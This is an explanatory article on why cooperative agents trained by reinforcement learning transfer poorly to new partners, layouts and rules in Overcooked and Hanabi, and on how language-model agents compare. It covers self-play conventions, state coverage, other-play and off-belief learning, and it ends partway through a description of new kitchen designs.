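# Why cooperative agents trained by reinforcement learning transfer poorly to new tasks, and how language-model agents compare

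## The two kinds of agent and the ways a task can change

Cooperative agents are computer programs that pursue a shared goal with other programs or with people. Researchers mostly study them in games, because a game has a score and a fixed list of moves and is easy to repeat. The established way to build such an agent is reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game repeatedly and adjusts itself to favor actions that earned reward. A newer way, dating from about 2023, starts with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. The researcher describes the game to the model in words and lets it choose the moves.

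Agents trained by reinforcement learning often play very well in the exact game they practised but badly when the map or their partner changes. Many researchers expect agents built on language models to cope better with such changes, because those models have general knowledge and can follow instructions. Testing this requires a careful definition of "generalisation", because the word covers several different demands, and an agent can meet one while failing another.

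### Learning a policy from reward

At every step of a game, an agent trained by reinforcement learning receives an observation (say, a grid of numbers giving the position of every object in a kitchen) and chooses an action from a fixed list. The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is usually zero. The agent's policy, which in current work is a neural network, maps what it has observed to an action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines the cooperative case as one in which all the agents receive a single joint reward, although each has to act on its own local view.

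The network starts with random weights, so the first games are nonsense. Improvement comes from reward that the agent stumbles upon. In Q-learning, the textbook method, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects it after every step:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

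Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $b$ runs over the actions available there, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The target $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next move, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate shifts toward it. Suppose all estimates begin at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and serving a soup pays 20. The first time the agent serves one by chance, its estimate for that last action rises from 0 to 2. In a later game, the estimate for the action that leads to the same spot rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 2, or about 0.2. Over very many games, the value spreads backward from the serving counter to the plate, the pot and the onions. Practical systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network, and many of them adjust the probabilities of actions directly, but they still learn from rewards in games they have played.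 This takes many games. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained each of their cooking agents for 3 billion steps.

A cooperative game also needs a partner, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of the learner. In this method, called self-play, both copies improve together and each adapts to the other's habits. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that the joint reward is a single number, so it cannot separate one agent's useful action from its teammate's useless one. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL, is the general name for settings in which several agents act and learn in one environment. "Reinforcement-learned agent" here means an agent whose policy comes entirely from reward in a game, with no pretraining on language.

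### Overcooked and Hanabi

Two games recur throughout this literature. One is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each cook has six actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. Both players receive a reward of 20 for each soup. An episode in their experiments lasts 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. The five layouts they designed pose different coordination problems. In Cramped Room, the main difficulty is avoiding collisions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit,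 the good strategy is to pass onions across the counter instead of walking around it.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, which Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

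- spend one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand;
- discard a card, which wins a token back;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

A perfect game scores 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but many researchers count the cards played up to that point, so some published scores are hard to compare.

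Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to spell out both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards it needs to play. Good teams therefore use conventions to give hints extra meaning. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all partners follow it. Carroll and colleagues cite trained agents for which the hint "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable. Another pair of colours would have worked equally well, so a new partner has no way to know the code.

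### Acting through a language model

Developers train a language model to predict text from a very large dataset, and then usually to follow instructions, rather than to play these games for reward. The model takes text or images as input and produces text, so turning it into an agent requires code that feeds it observations and carries out its replies. Researchers call this code a "scaffold" or a "harness", with no settled distinction between the two. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that "scaffold" tends to mean what developers assemble before the model runs, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, while "harness" increasingly means everything around the model. Here, "scaffold" means all of this code.

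*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical language-model agent. Its memory holds the rules, the objective, the possible actions, a text description of the current observation and a list of the agent's earlier actions, all of which go into the prompt. The model reasons in text and names an action, such as picking up an onion from a particular dispenser. A grounding module translates that phrase into moves on the grid and filters out infeasible moves. The researchers write a separate grounding module for each game.

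*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game that both kinds of agent can play, each through its own interface. The reinforcement-learned agents receive pixels or an array of symbols and choose among 60 numbered actions. Their knowledge of the rules is implicit in weights shaped by a very large number of practice steps. The language models instead receive the rules at every step, along with their local observation as text, the legal actions, messages from teammates, a private scratchpad, and the last eight observations and actions. They must reply with exactly one valid action.

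It is unclear how much of the play comes from the scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) separates scaffolding that stays the same across environments, such as a file system and a command shell, from scaffolding that a developer writes for one family of games. In its tests, moving a single rule from the instructions into the controlling code raised scores. Under Rodionov's distinction, the grounding module for Overcooked is environment-specific. A programmer has already solved the problem of walking to the dispenser, and a programmer also solves the corresponding problem when the same language model moves to Hanabi. Anyone claiming that "the agent" transferred between the games should therefore specify which parts of it stayed fixed.

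### The score of a pair in a task

Jha and colleagues give a compact way to state what researchers measure. A two-player cooperative Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and both players' actions, a reward function $R$ shared by both players, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps. The word "Markov" signals that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. A task fixes where the game starts. The score of a partner and an agent in a task is then the expected total reward of the pair:

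$$S(\text{partner}, \text{agent}, \text{task}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R\left(s_t, a_t^{\text{partner}}, a_t^{\text{agent}}\right)\right]$$

In Overcooked this is 20 times the expected number of soups. Hanabi players do not see the whole state, so each policy takes as input the history of what its player has observed. The score works the same way as in Overcooked.

The self-play score, $S(\pi, \pi, m)$, is what a policy $\pi$ earns on task $m$ when paired with a copy of itself. The cross-play score is what it earns with a partner it did not train with, usually a second policy trained by the same algorithm from a different random seed. The seed sets the network's initial weights and its early random choices, so separate runs often settle on different conventions. Suppose two policies score 200 and 180 with their own copies, and 60 or 40 with each other, depending on which one starts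 on which side of the kitchen. Average self-play is 190, average cross-play is 50, and the drop is 140. A drop of that size means that the agents rely on arbitrary habits from training.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used this test in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* to measure zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without having practiced together. They rightly described it as an easily run proxy for play with humans. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) separates cross-play within one algorithm from cross-play between algorithms, because the first kind doesn't show how well agents work with partners trained by another algorithm. Agents trained from different seeds do seem to be decent stand-ins for agents built by independent programmers using the same algorithm. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*,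 Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the coding details of one algorithm across 11 implementations and found that agents coordinated across implementations about as well as across seeds. However, they tested only one game, and all the agents had learned by the same algorithm, so the partners were much less unfamiliar than a human would be.

A drop can also compare tasks, with the score in practised kitchens on one side and the score in new ones on the other. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the generalisation gap and warn against reading it alone. Some invented numbers show why:

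| Agent | Practised kitchen | New kitchen | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| C, which moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agent A loses half its score in the new kitchen but still serves six soups there, against an average of three and a half for B, so A is the better agent for that kitchen. Judged by the drop in score, B looks far better than A, and C looks best of all because it has never served a soup and so has no score to lose. The drop is still useful when a buyer can test an agent only in its home kitchen, because a small drop makes the home score a better forecast of performance elsewhere. But Kirk and colleagues recommend performance under the test conditions as the main measure, with the drop as an extra, and that seems right.

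The new kitchen may also be harder, in which case part of A's drop would come from the kitchen's difficulty. A good control is an agent trained directly on the test condition, which shows what score is achievable there. Carroll and colleagues used this control for new partners by training a "gold standard" agent with the same human model that served as the test partner.

For language-model agents, the drop from self-play to cross-play is hard to interpret for a different reason. Two copies of a language model that play Overcooked together share weights and a prompt, so they may well make similar guesses, but no joint training has adapted them to each other. Agashe and colleagues use the same prompt and set-up whether the partner is a copy or a stranger. A language-model agent may therefore show a small drop partly because joint training never raised its self-play score. It is safer to compare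 the two kinds of agent by their scores in the unfamiliar condition.

The same score also defines the training objective. Plain self-play on one kitchen maximises $S(\pi, \pi, m)$ for a single $m$. Training for partner diversity maximises the average score over many partners in that kitchen, while training for environment diversity still pairs the agent with a copy of itself but averages over many kitchens. The task distribution is the collection of tasks from which training or test episodes come, and a narrow one may contain a single layout.

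### Five changes under one name

Kirk and colleagues list what can vary between tasks for a single agent: the starting state, the dynamics, the observations and the reward, with the set of actions held fixed. They leave out teammates. As they say, one could treat a partner as part of the dynamics, but the methods for coping with partners are quite different. For cooperative games, it helps to separate five kinds of change.

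| Change | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New partner | Task, rules, team size | A cook who always fetches plates first |
| New layout | Rules, actions, team size | The pot stands on the opposite wall |
| New rules or recipes | Usually the map and the controls | A soup that needs two onions |
| Different number of agents | The written rules | Hanabi with five players instead of two |
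| Different game | Perhaps only that the team shares a reward | From Overcooked to Hanabi |

A new partner hurts performance especially in cooperative games, because wrong expectations about a teammate lower the whole team's score. The same mistake about an opponent tends to be harmless. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent prepares for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 that requires the partner to do its part, but the partner blunders and both get 1.

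Jha and colleagues treat a new layout as a change to the starting state only, with the same transition and reward functions, though the effect is often significant. New rules change the transition or reward function itself. Kirk and colleagues observe that when the reward varies, the policy often needs some indication of the current goal, because otherwise no single policy can do well on every task. A network that receives only the positions of objects can't be told that soup now needs two onions, so it can only detect the change during play.

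Changing the number of agents is a separate category because it can change a task a great deal without changing any of the rules. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* that a Hanabi team has eight hint tokens whether it has two players or five, so the best strategy depends on team size. Adding a player also creates an engineering problem. The standard Hanabi software encodes the table as a string of bits and each possible action as a slot in a list. The structure of both changes with the number of players, and a network built for two players has no slot for a hint to the fifth. *CORD* (2025) tests team size and partner identity separately. One test changes the number of agents, and another replaces part of the team with built-in agents that the learned policy has never played with.

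The last kind of change is a switch to a different game. A network trained to play Overcooked has no output for a Hanabi move such as "tell player two about the red cards", so researchers can't measure its Hanabi score without rebuilding it. A language-model agent can at least produce a legal move in both games if someone has written the scaffold.

### Cases that strain the categories

Moving the onion dispenser two tiles to the left creates a new layout under the definition above, since the dispenser's position belongs to the starting state. But one could also describe each kitchen as a separate game, with the dispenser's position written into the transition function ("interacting with this tile yields an onion"), and then the same move changes the rules. Both descriptions are mathematically valid, so it is more useful to ask whether the change alters what the team should do. If both cooks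 can still reach the dispenser, they can keep their old plan and walk a slightly different route, but if only one can reach it, they need a new division of labour. Two experiments that both report results on "unseen layouts" can differ a great deal in how many of their layouts require a new division of labour.

A game whose rules appear in the prompt is harder to classify. A language-model agent that has never played ALEM but reads the rules at every step is playing a new game, with information that a reinforcement-learned agent in the same position would not receive. Kirk and colleagues would say that the context is observed. The ability to use written rules is a legitimate advantage of language models and part of the case for them. But when an experiment gives the rules to one agent and leaves the other to infer everything from play, the results reflect the effect of having the rules as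 well as differences between the agents.

It is also uncertain whether a task is new to a language model. Bard and colleagues quote strategy guides by human Hanabi players, and a model pretrained on a large share of the web has quite possibly been trained on some of them. Tessera and colleagues had the same concern because their world borrows crafting recipes from an existing game. They compared prompts that disclosed different amounts of the rules to see how well a model could do with prior knowledge alone.

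Some agents have features of both kinds. The Hanabi agent of Sudhakar and colleagues receives its view of the game as text and processes it with a small pretrained language model, two layers of a network called TinyBERT. It then learns to play from reward, through ordinary self-play. For most purposes it belongs with the reinforcement-learned agents, because its policy comes from Hanabi games and nobody instructs it in words. Its pretraining makes that classification imperfect, though, and its results provide evidence about representing a game as text that results from either pure kind cannot.

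### Zero-shot transfer, in-context adaptation and further training

An agent can cope with a change in three ways. In zero-shot transfer, it enters the new condition without any training on it or data from it. With in-context adaptation, it changes its behaviour during use based on what it has observed or read, but its weights stay fixed. Further training changes the weights, as when Sudhakar and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a dataset of expert Hanabi play.

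The first two overlap. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* describes zero-shot coordination as a setting in which agents may not change their policies for an unseen partner, while Kirk and colleagues allow adaptation within a single episode. These statements are compatible because a policy can take the whole history as input, so a fixed policy can still respond to what a partner does. Jha and colleagues use a toy game in which two players must end up on different green squares, one above and one below. The rule "go up if the other player goes down, and down if the other goes up" is a fixed policy that adapts to whoever the other player is.

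"Zero-shot" means different things in the two research traditions. For a reinforcement-learned agent, it means no training on the test condition, though the agent may have trained for billions of steps in closely related ones. For a language-model agent, as Tessera and colleagues use the term, it means no training for the game at all, though the agent gets a full briefing and a running record of recent play. A table that lists both as "zero-shot" is accurate by each convention, but it doesn't show that the reinforcement-learned agent has had far more practice and the language-model agent far more instruction.

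Experience that carries over from one game to the next falls somewhere in between. Rodionov had agents play seven tutorial mazes before a target maze. This gave the agents relevant practice without changing their weights, but the practice did not always help. Kirk and colleagues would not count adaptation across several test episodes as zero-shot. It might still be the most natural arrangement for somebody deploying an agent, since new employees also get time to learn a job.

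### The argument in premises

With these terms fixed, the case for language-model agents goes as follows:

1. Researchers train reinforcement-learned agents on narrow task distributions.
2. Such training yields policies that fail outside those distributions.
3. Language models have broad pretraining, and a user can describe a task to them in words.
4. That breadth carries over to cooperation.
5. So language-model agents cooperate better across tasks than reinforcement-learned agents do.

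Jha and colleagues state the first two premises almost explicitly when they write that prior work has focused on training agents for a single task and that the resulting models do not generalise even to highly similar tasks. Agashe and colleagues assert a version of the conclusion limited to partners, reporting that language-model agents are robust to unseen partners, unlike reinforcement-learning methods.

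Premise 1 describes a habit of researchers, which can change. If training on many kitchens fixes the weakness, the argument is a case against narrow training and has little bearing on reinforcement learning itself. Premise 2 is an empirical claim that may hold for some of the five changes and not others. For example, a policy could still work after a pot is moved but fail with an unfamiliar partner.

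Premise 3 combines two advantages that an agent may not always have together. A prompt can state a new recipe exactly, but it can't state a partner's private convention if nobody has asked the partner about it. For that change, the agent has only its general knowledge and whatever it learns during play. The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the least obvious. An agent that knows a great deal about kitchens, and even about teamwork as people describe it in writing, may still fail to step aside at the right moment for a cook carrying a full plate.

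The conclusion also doesn't follow from premises 1 and 2. Even if reinforcement-learned agents lose a lot when conditions change, language-model agents may not end up ahead. Agent A in the kitchen example lost 120 points and still beat Agent B, so we can't tell which agent is ahead from the size of the loss without the scores.

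## Why training on one task can produce a policy that works only there

Several features of reinforcement learning give reason to expect premise 2, that narrow training yields policies that fail elsewhere. Some affect even a single agent in a maze. Others arise only when an agent has to work with a partner, and these matter less for new tasks than the literature's focus on partners might suggest.

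### States that training never reaches

Suppose two copies of a policy $\pi$ practise in one kitchen $m$. Their score is an average over all possible games, weighted by how likely each game is. If $\tau$ stands for a complete game and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward, then

$$S(\pi,\pi,m)=\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,R(\tau), \qquad P(\tau)=p_m(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t^1\mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t^2\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t^1,a_t^2)$$

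Here $p_m(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state, $a_t^1$ and $a_t^2$ are the two cooks' actions, and $T$ is the transition function. A game that passes through a state the pair never reaches has probability zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. Changing what $\pi$ does in unreached states therefore doesn't change the training score. If a kitchen has 10,000 states and the trained pair reaches 500 of them, there are $6^{9500}$ ways to assign one of the six actions to each of the other 9,500, all with the same score. Some of those policies would cope well with a stranger or a moved pot, while others would fail, for example by walking into a wall.

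In practice, training also affects the agent's choices in unvisited states. The agent visits many more states early in training than later, and its neural network uses the same weights for every state. A cook that has learned to walk around one counter can therefore probably do so from a tile it has never stood on, although the objective doesn't reward it for this.

Training can even make behaviour off the usual path worse. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this in a small maze where an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour. At first the agent needs to remember the signal. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, its location is enough to pick the right goal, and the network can drop the signal without losing any reward. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, so that the agent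 slid from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a popular method that learns only from games played by the current policy, could no longer find the correct goal. Their score on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they committed to a route.

More varied experience helped. DQN, which also learns from stored experience of earlier policies, handled the ice well when it kept the last 100,000 steps but deteriorated when it kept only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but random actions weren't enough in another maze, where the agent had to collect a key before going to a door. Suau and colleagues designed these tiny environments to show the effect and leave open how common it is in realistic settings.

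With two agents, poor coverage can look like a failure to communicate. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Button number $a$ lights bulb $2a$ for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. An even number always means a cat, so the players don't need to agree on a code. But a Bob who trained with an Alice who mostly pressed button 3 has mostly seen bulbs 6 and 7, and he may guess badly when a new Alice lights bulb 0. Ten pairs trained by self-play did well with their own partners but failed with many partners from other pairs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

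### Two robots in a corridor

Bob can in principle work out the right answer with any partner, but some games have no such answer. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each has to step to its own left or right at the same moment. They pass if both step left or both step right, and otherwise they collide. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* and point out that robots from separate self-play runs would crash half the time.

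The general calculation is short. Suppose there are $k$ equally good conventions, and each training run settles on one of them independently and uniformly at random. The chance that both runs settle on any particular convention is $1/k^2$, and there are $k$ conventions to match on:

$$P(\text{match})=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k}=\frac{1}{k}$$

In the corridor, $k$ is 2. If passing pays 1 and colliding pays 0, each robot scores 1 with its own copy and an average of 0.5 with a robot from another run. If a task has five independent two-way choices, the probabilities of matching multiply, so agents from two different runs agree on all five only once in 32 times. Uniform choice is the worst case, though. If 90% of training runs settled on the right-hand side, two of them would match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

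More practice would not teach the robot to use the other side too. Let $p$ be the probability that each copy steps right. A step to the right then succeeds with probability $p$ and a step to the left with probability $1-p$. At $p=0.5$ the two are equally good, but a little early luck might move $p$ to 0.6. Stepping right then works 60% of the time and stepping left only 40%, so learning increases $p$ further, which makes stepping left even less successful. By the time $p$ is close to 1, almost every step to the left ends in a collision. Even if both copies switched together, they would gain nothing, since they already have the maximum score.

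People often solve coordination problems with customs from outside the game, like the local rule about which side of the road to drive on. Researchers studying zero-shot coordination usually rule this out by assuming that the agents share no labels for their actions. A language model may have learned such customs from text, which is one reason to expect it to do better on these problems.

### What other-play and off-belief learning change

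Other-play, the method that *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduced, alters the training partner. In each game the partner is still a copy of the agent, but the algorithm relabels its observations and actions at random, using only relabelings $\phi$ that leave the game itself unchanged. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[S(\phi(\pi),\pi,m)\big]$$

In the corridor, $\phi$ swaps left and right for the partner in half of the games. A robot that always steps to the right then passes only half the time, and so does any other robot that relies on picking a side. Suppose the robots can also slow down and squeeze past each other safely, for a reward of 0.8. Robots trained by self-play would ignore this option because a successful sidestep earns 1, while robots trained by other-play would choose it because sidestepping earns them only 0.5 on average.

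In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the colours of the cards during training. Agents trained without this relabeling scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves, but averaged only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the average with those agents to 15.32. Training the network to also predict which cards were playable raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

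Other-play removes only conventions that depend on the relabelings its designers supply. One Hanabi agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't remove this convention, because it works the same way for every colour. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that several incompatible policies can tie for the best other-play score, so separate runs may still learn different ones. They fix this with a tie-breaking rule that all the designers share, but argue, reasonably, that such a rule is the kind of prior arrangement the exercise was meant to exclude.

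Removing a bad convention can leave agents with no way to coordinate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players must privately pick the same card out of five. Other-play stops them from learning "always pick green" but gives them no other way to choose. Letting each agent see where its partner's attention is directed improved cross-play in both the card game and a more complex cooking task. Agents built this way need a partner whose attention they can observe.

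*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes how an agent interprets its partner. The agent plans as though a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen all past actions and the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$, will choose all future ones. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, a Hanabi hint of "green" means only that the card is green, because a random player does not choose hints to signal anything else. The agent still learns to give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts.

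In a toy game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal himself. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Self-play agents used the light as a code, and when the researchers gave these agents new partners, about half of the new pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10. Agents trained by off-belief learning removed the barrier and scored 5 in every pairing.

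For a given $\pi_0$, the method has a unique solution, so independent runs should arrive at the same policy. In two-player Hanabi, the version that started from random play used almost no conventions and scored 20.92 with itself and 20.85 with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues then used the result as the new $\pi_0$ and repeated the process. By the fourth round, the scores were 24.10 and 23.76.

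Off-belief learning doesn't solve the corridor problem, however. Its guarantee of a unique policy fails when both robots move at once. To work around this, it treats the moves as consecutive, and the robot that moves second assumes the other followed $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ is a coin toss, both sides look equally good, so the robots keep tossing coins and still collide half the time. A $\pi_0$ that prefers the right would fix this, but it would require someone to choose the convention in advance.

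Avoiding conventions is also a disadvantage when the partner uses them, as *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out. In the Hanabi tests, the fourth-round agents averaged only 14.46 with a partner that signalled playable cards by their rank. They scored 16.76 with a model that imitates human players, about twice the 8.55 that other-play agents scored.

More recent work suggests that simpler changes to self-play can avoid much of this problem. Benintendi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which ordinary training with an unusually large bonus for random behaviour gave the best cross-play scores between seeds in Hanabi. Sudhakar and colleagues trained a text-reading Hanabi agent by plain self-play and found that, in two-player games, it did about as well with agents from other runs as with itself. They suggest that text helps because two situations that differ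 only in colour share nearly all their words. They used only three training runs per method, but the result is evidence against the idea that self-play inevitably leads to private codes.

### Inputs and outputs that don't fit the new task

A network that receives only the positions of objects can't detect a change of recipe, however long it trains. The designer can add an input that shows the current order, but the agent must also train on different orders to learn to use it. If every order in training was for onion soup, the weights that process the symbol for broccoli soup never affected the score, so the agent's response to that symbol is as unconstrained as its behaviour in any other unvisited state.

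The network's architecture can also hinder transfer. The cooking agents of Gessler and colleagues receive the kitchen as a grid with separate channels for each ingredient, so a new ingredient adds channels for which the network has no weights. Later layers flatten the grid into a fixed-length list, so the network can't accept a bigger kitchen. Engineers can reserve spare channels and pad small kitchens to a maximum size, but only for changes they foresee. Even if they rebuilt an Overcooked network for Hanabi, the layers they kept would have had no training on cards.

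The Hanabi agent of Sudhakar and colleagues avoids part of this problem. Its network has no fixed list of moves. It reads a short description of each legal move, such as "reveal blue 2", and estimates its value by combining it with a description of the game:

$$Q(s,a)=f(s)^{\top}g(a)$$

Here $f$ turns the state of the game into a list of numbers, and $g$ does the same for the move. The network can score any number of moves, so an agent trained in two-player games can also play five-player games. The researchers also tested an agent that read the game as text but kept the fixed list of moves. It transferred less well, especially from a setting with many moves to one with fewer. Both agents learned from reward through self-play, so this obstacle seems to come from the interface that designers usually choose, not from reinforcement learning itself.

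### Not knowing which task it is

An agent can have all the information it needs and still have too little experience to interpret it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map at the entrance or peek through the enclosure windows, and peeking works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot learns to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But it may misread the maps of new zoos, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking would work better there, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

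To formalise this, the researchers treat the agent's ignorance as a hidden part of the world. Let $D$ be everything the agent experienced in training. Many different environments $M$ are consistent with $D$, and $P(M\mid D)$ is the probability of each one given that experience. Each new episode amounts to drawing one environment from this distribution without telling the agent which. The expected score on a new task is then

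$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's expected score in environment $M$. A decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state is a "partially observable Markov decision process", or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one an "epistemic POMDP" because the hidden part is a gap in the agent's knowledge. The agent may see the whole kitchen or the whole map and still face such a problem.

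The simplest example is a game in which an agent guesses what a picture shows until it is right, losing a point for every wrong guess. Suppose that, given the agent's training, a new picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a coat, and that the agent has at most ten guesses. If it says "shirt" every time, it loses 0.4 × 10, or 4 points on average. If it switches to "coat" after one failure, it loses only 0.4. An agent without memory can't tell that it has already failed, so its best strategy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, which loses about 1 point on average. When the researchers ran this game with photographs of clothing, a standard DQN agent repeated its wrong guesses. Variants that changed their answer after a mistake had the same training score but did better on new pictures.

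This is why the best policy for unseen tasks may need to adapt as it acts. Earlier events in the episode are evidence about which task the agent is in, and a policy needs memory to use that evidence. A cook who doesn't know whether soup takes two onions or three should find out early and remember the answer, but training only on three-onion soup doesn't reward a policy for checking. The theory concerns single agents, but a partner with unknown habits poses the same kind of problem. For example, if the robots in the corridor had a few seconds before they met, one could watch which way the other was leaning.

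Making the agent more random is an unreliable substitute. A good maze-solving agent should act decisively in familiar mazes and explore in strange ones, but a general bonus for randomness ignores how much the agent knows. A more targeted method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. In tests on four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than that of its initial random policy, a decline that LEEP avoided. LEEP's policies have no memory, so these results show that hedging under uncertainty helps but don't test adaptation during an episode.

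### How much of the failure in Overcooked comes from coverage

Poor coverage and clashing conventions can both make a self-play agent do badly with a new partner. Carroll and colleagues mentioned both in the original Overcooked study. Gessler and colleagues noticed that the agents from that study could fail even in the simplest kitchen. If a human player left plates on several counters, the agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. This looks more like a failure to handle an unfamiliar situation than a clash of conventions.

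To separate the two causes, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten with a change to the starting states. At each of ten stages they had all ten agents in the second group play with one another and saved every tenth state. Each agent then went on practising with its own copy, but every game began from a randomly chosen saved state. No agent ever learned alongside a different partner, so two agents had no chance to work out a shared convention, and both groups trained for the same number of steps. The average scores were:

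| Layout | Ordinary, own copy | Ordinary, other agents | Varied starts, own copy | Varied starts, other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, there was almost no drop from self-play to cross-play to begin with. In the other three, the drop shrank from 118 to 71 (Coordination Ring), from 61 to 8, and from 104 to 44. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures in the original game come from poor coverage. Judged by scores with unfamiliar partners, that seems right for these layouts. The drop in Coordination Ring is still large partly because the agents also got better with their own copies. Their score with other agents doubled, to within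 16 points of what ordinary agents achieve with themselves.

This result has two limitations. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so each agent had practised from situations its partners tend to create, and an outsider might create different ones. Because all ten drew on one pool of states, they may also have developed similar habits, in which case some of the improvement would come from better-matched conventions. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) describes a related method for single agents in which the states come from separately trained agents. A similar design with separate test partners would be a stricter test in Overcooked.

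*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) tested Overcooked agents in awkward situations constructed for the purpose. Training from more diverse states improved the agents' results on these tests but lowered their average reward in ordinary validation games.

Gessler and colleagues then built new kitchens in which coverage shouldn't be enough. Cooks can see only nearby tiles, and only one of the two can see the recipe, which varies. A wrong delivery loses 20 points. In one type, the informed cook can spend points to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner. In another, the cooks learn only from the result of each delivery, so they have to work out a code as they play. In a third, the informed cook can demonstrate the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

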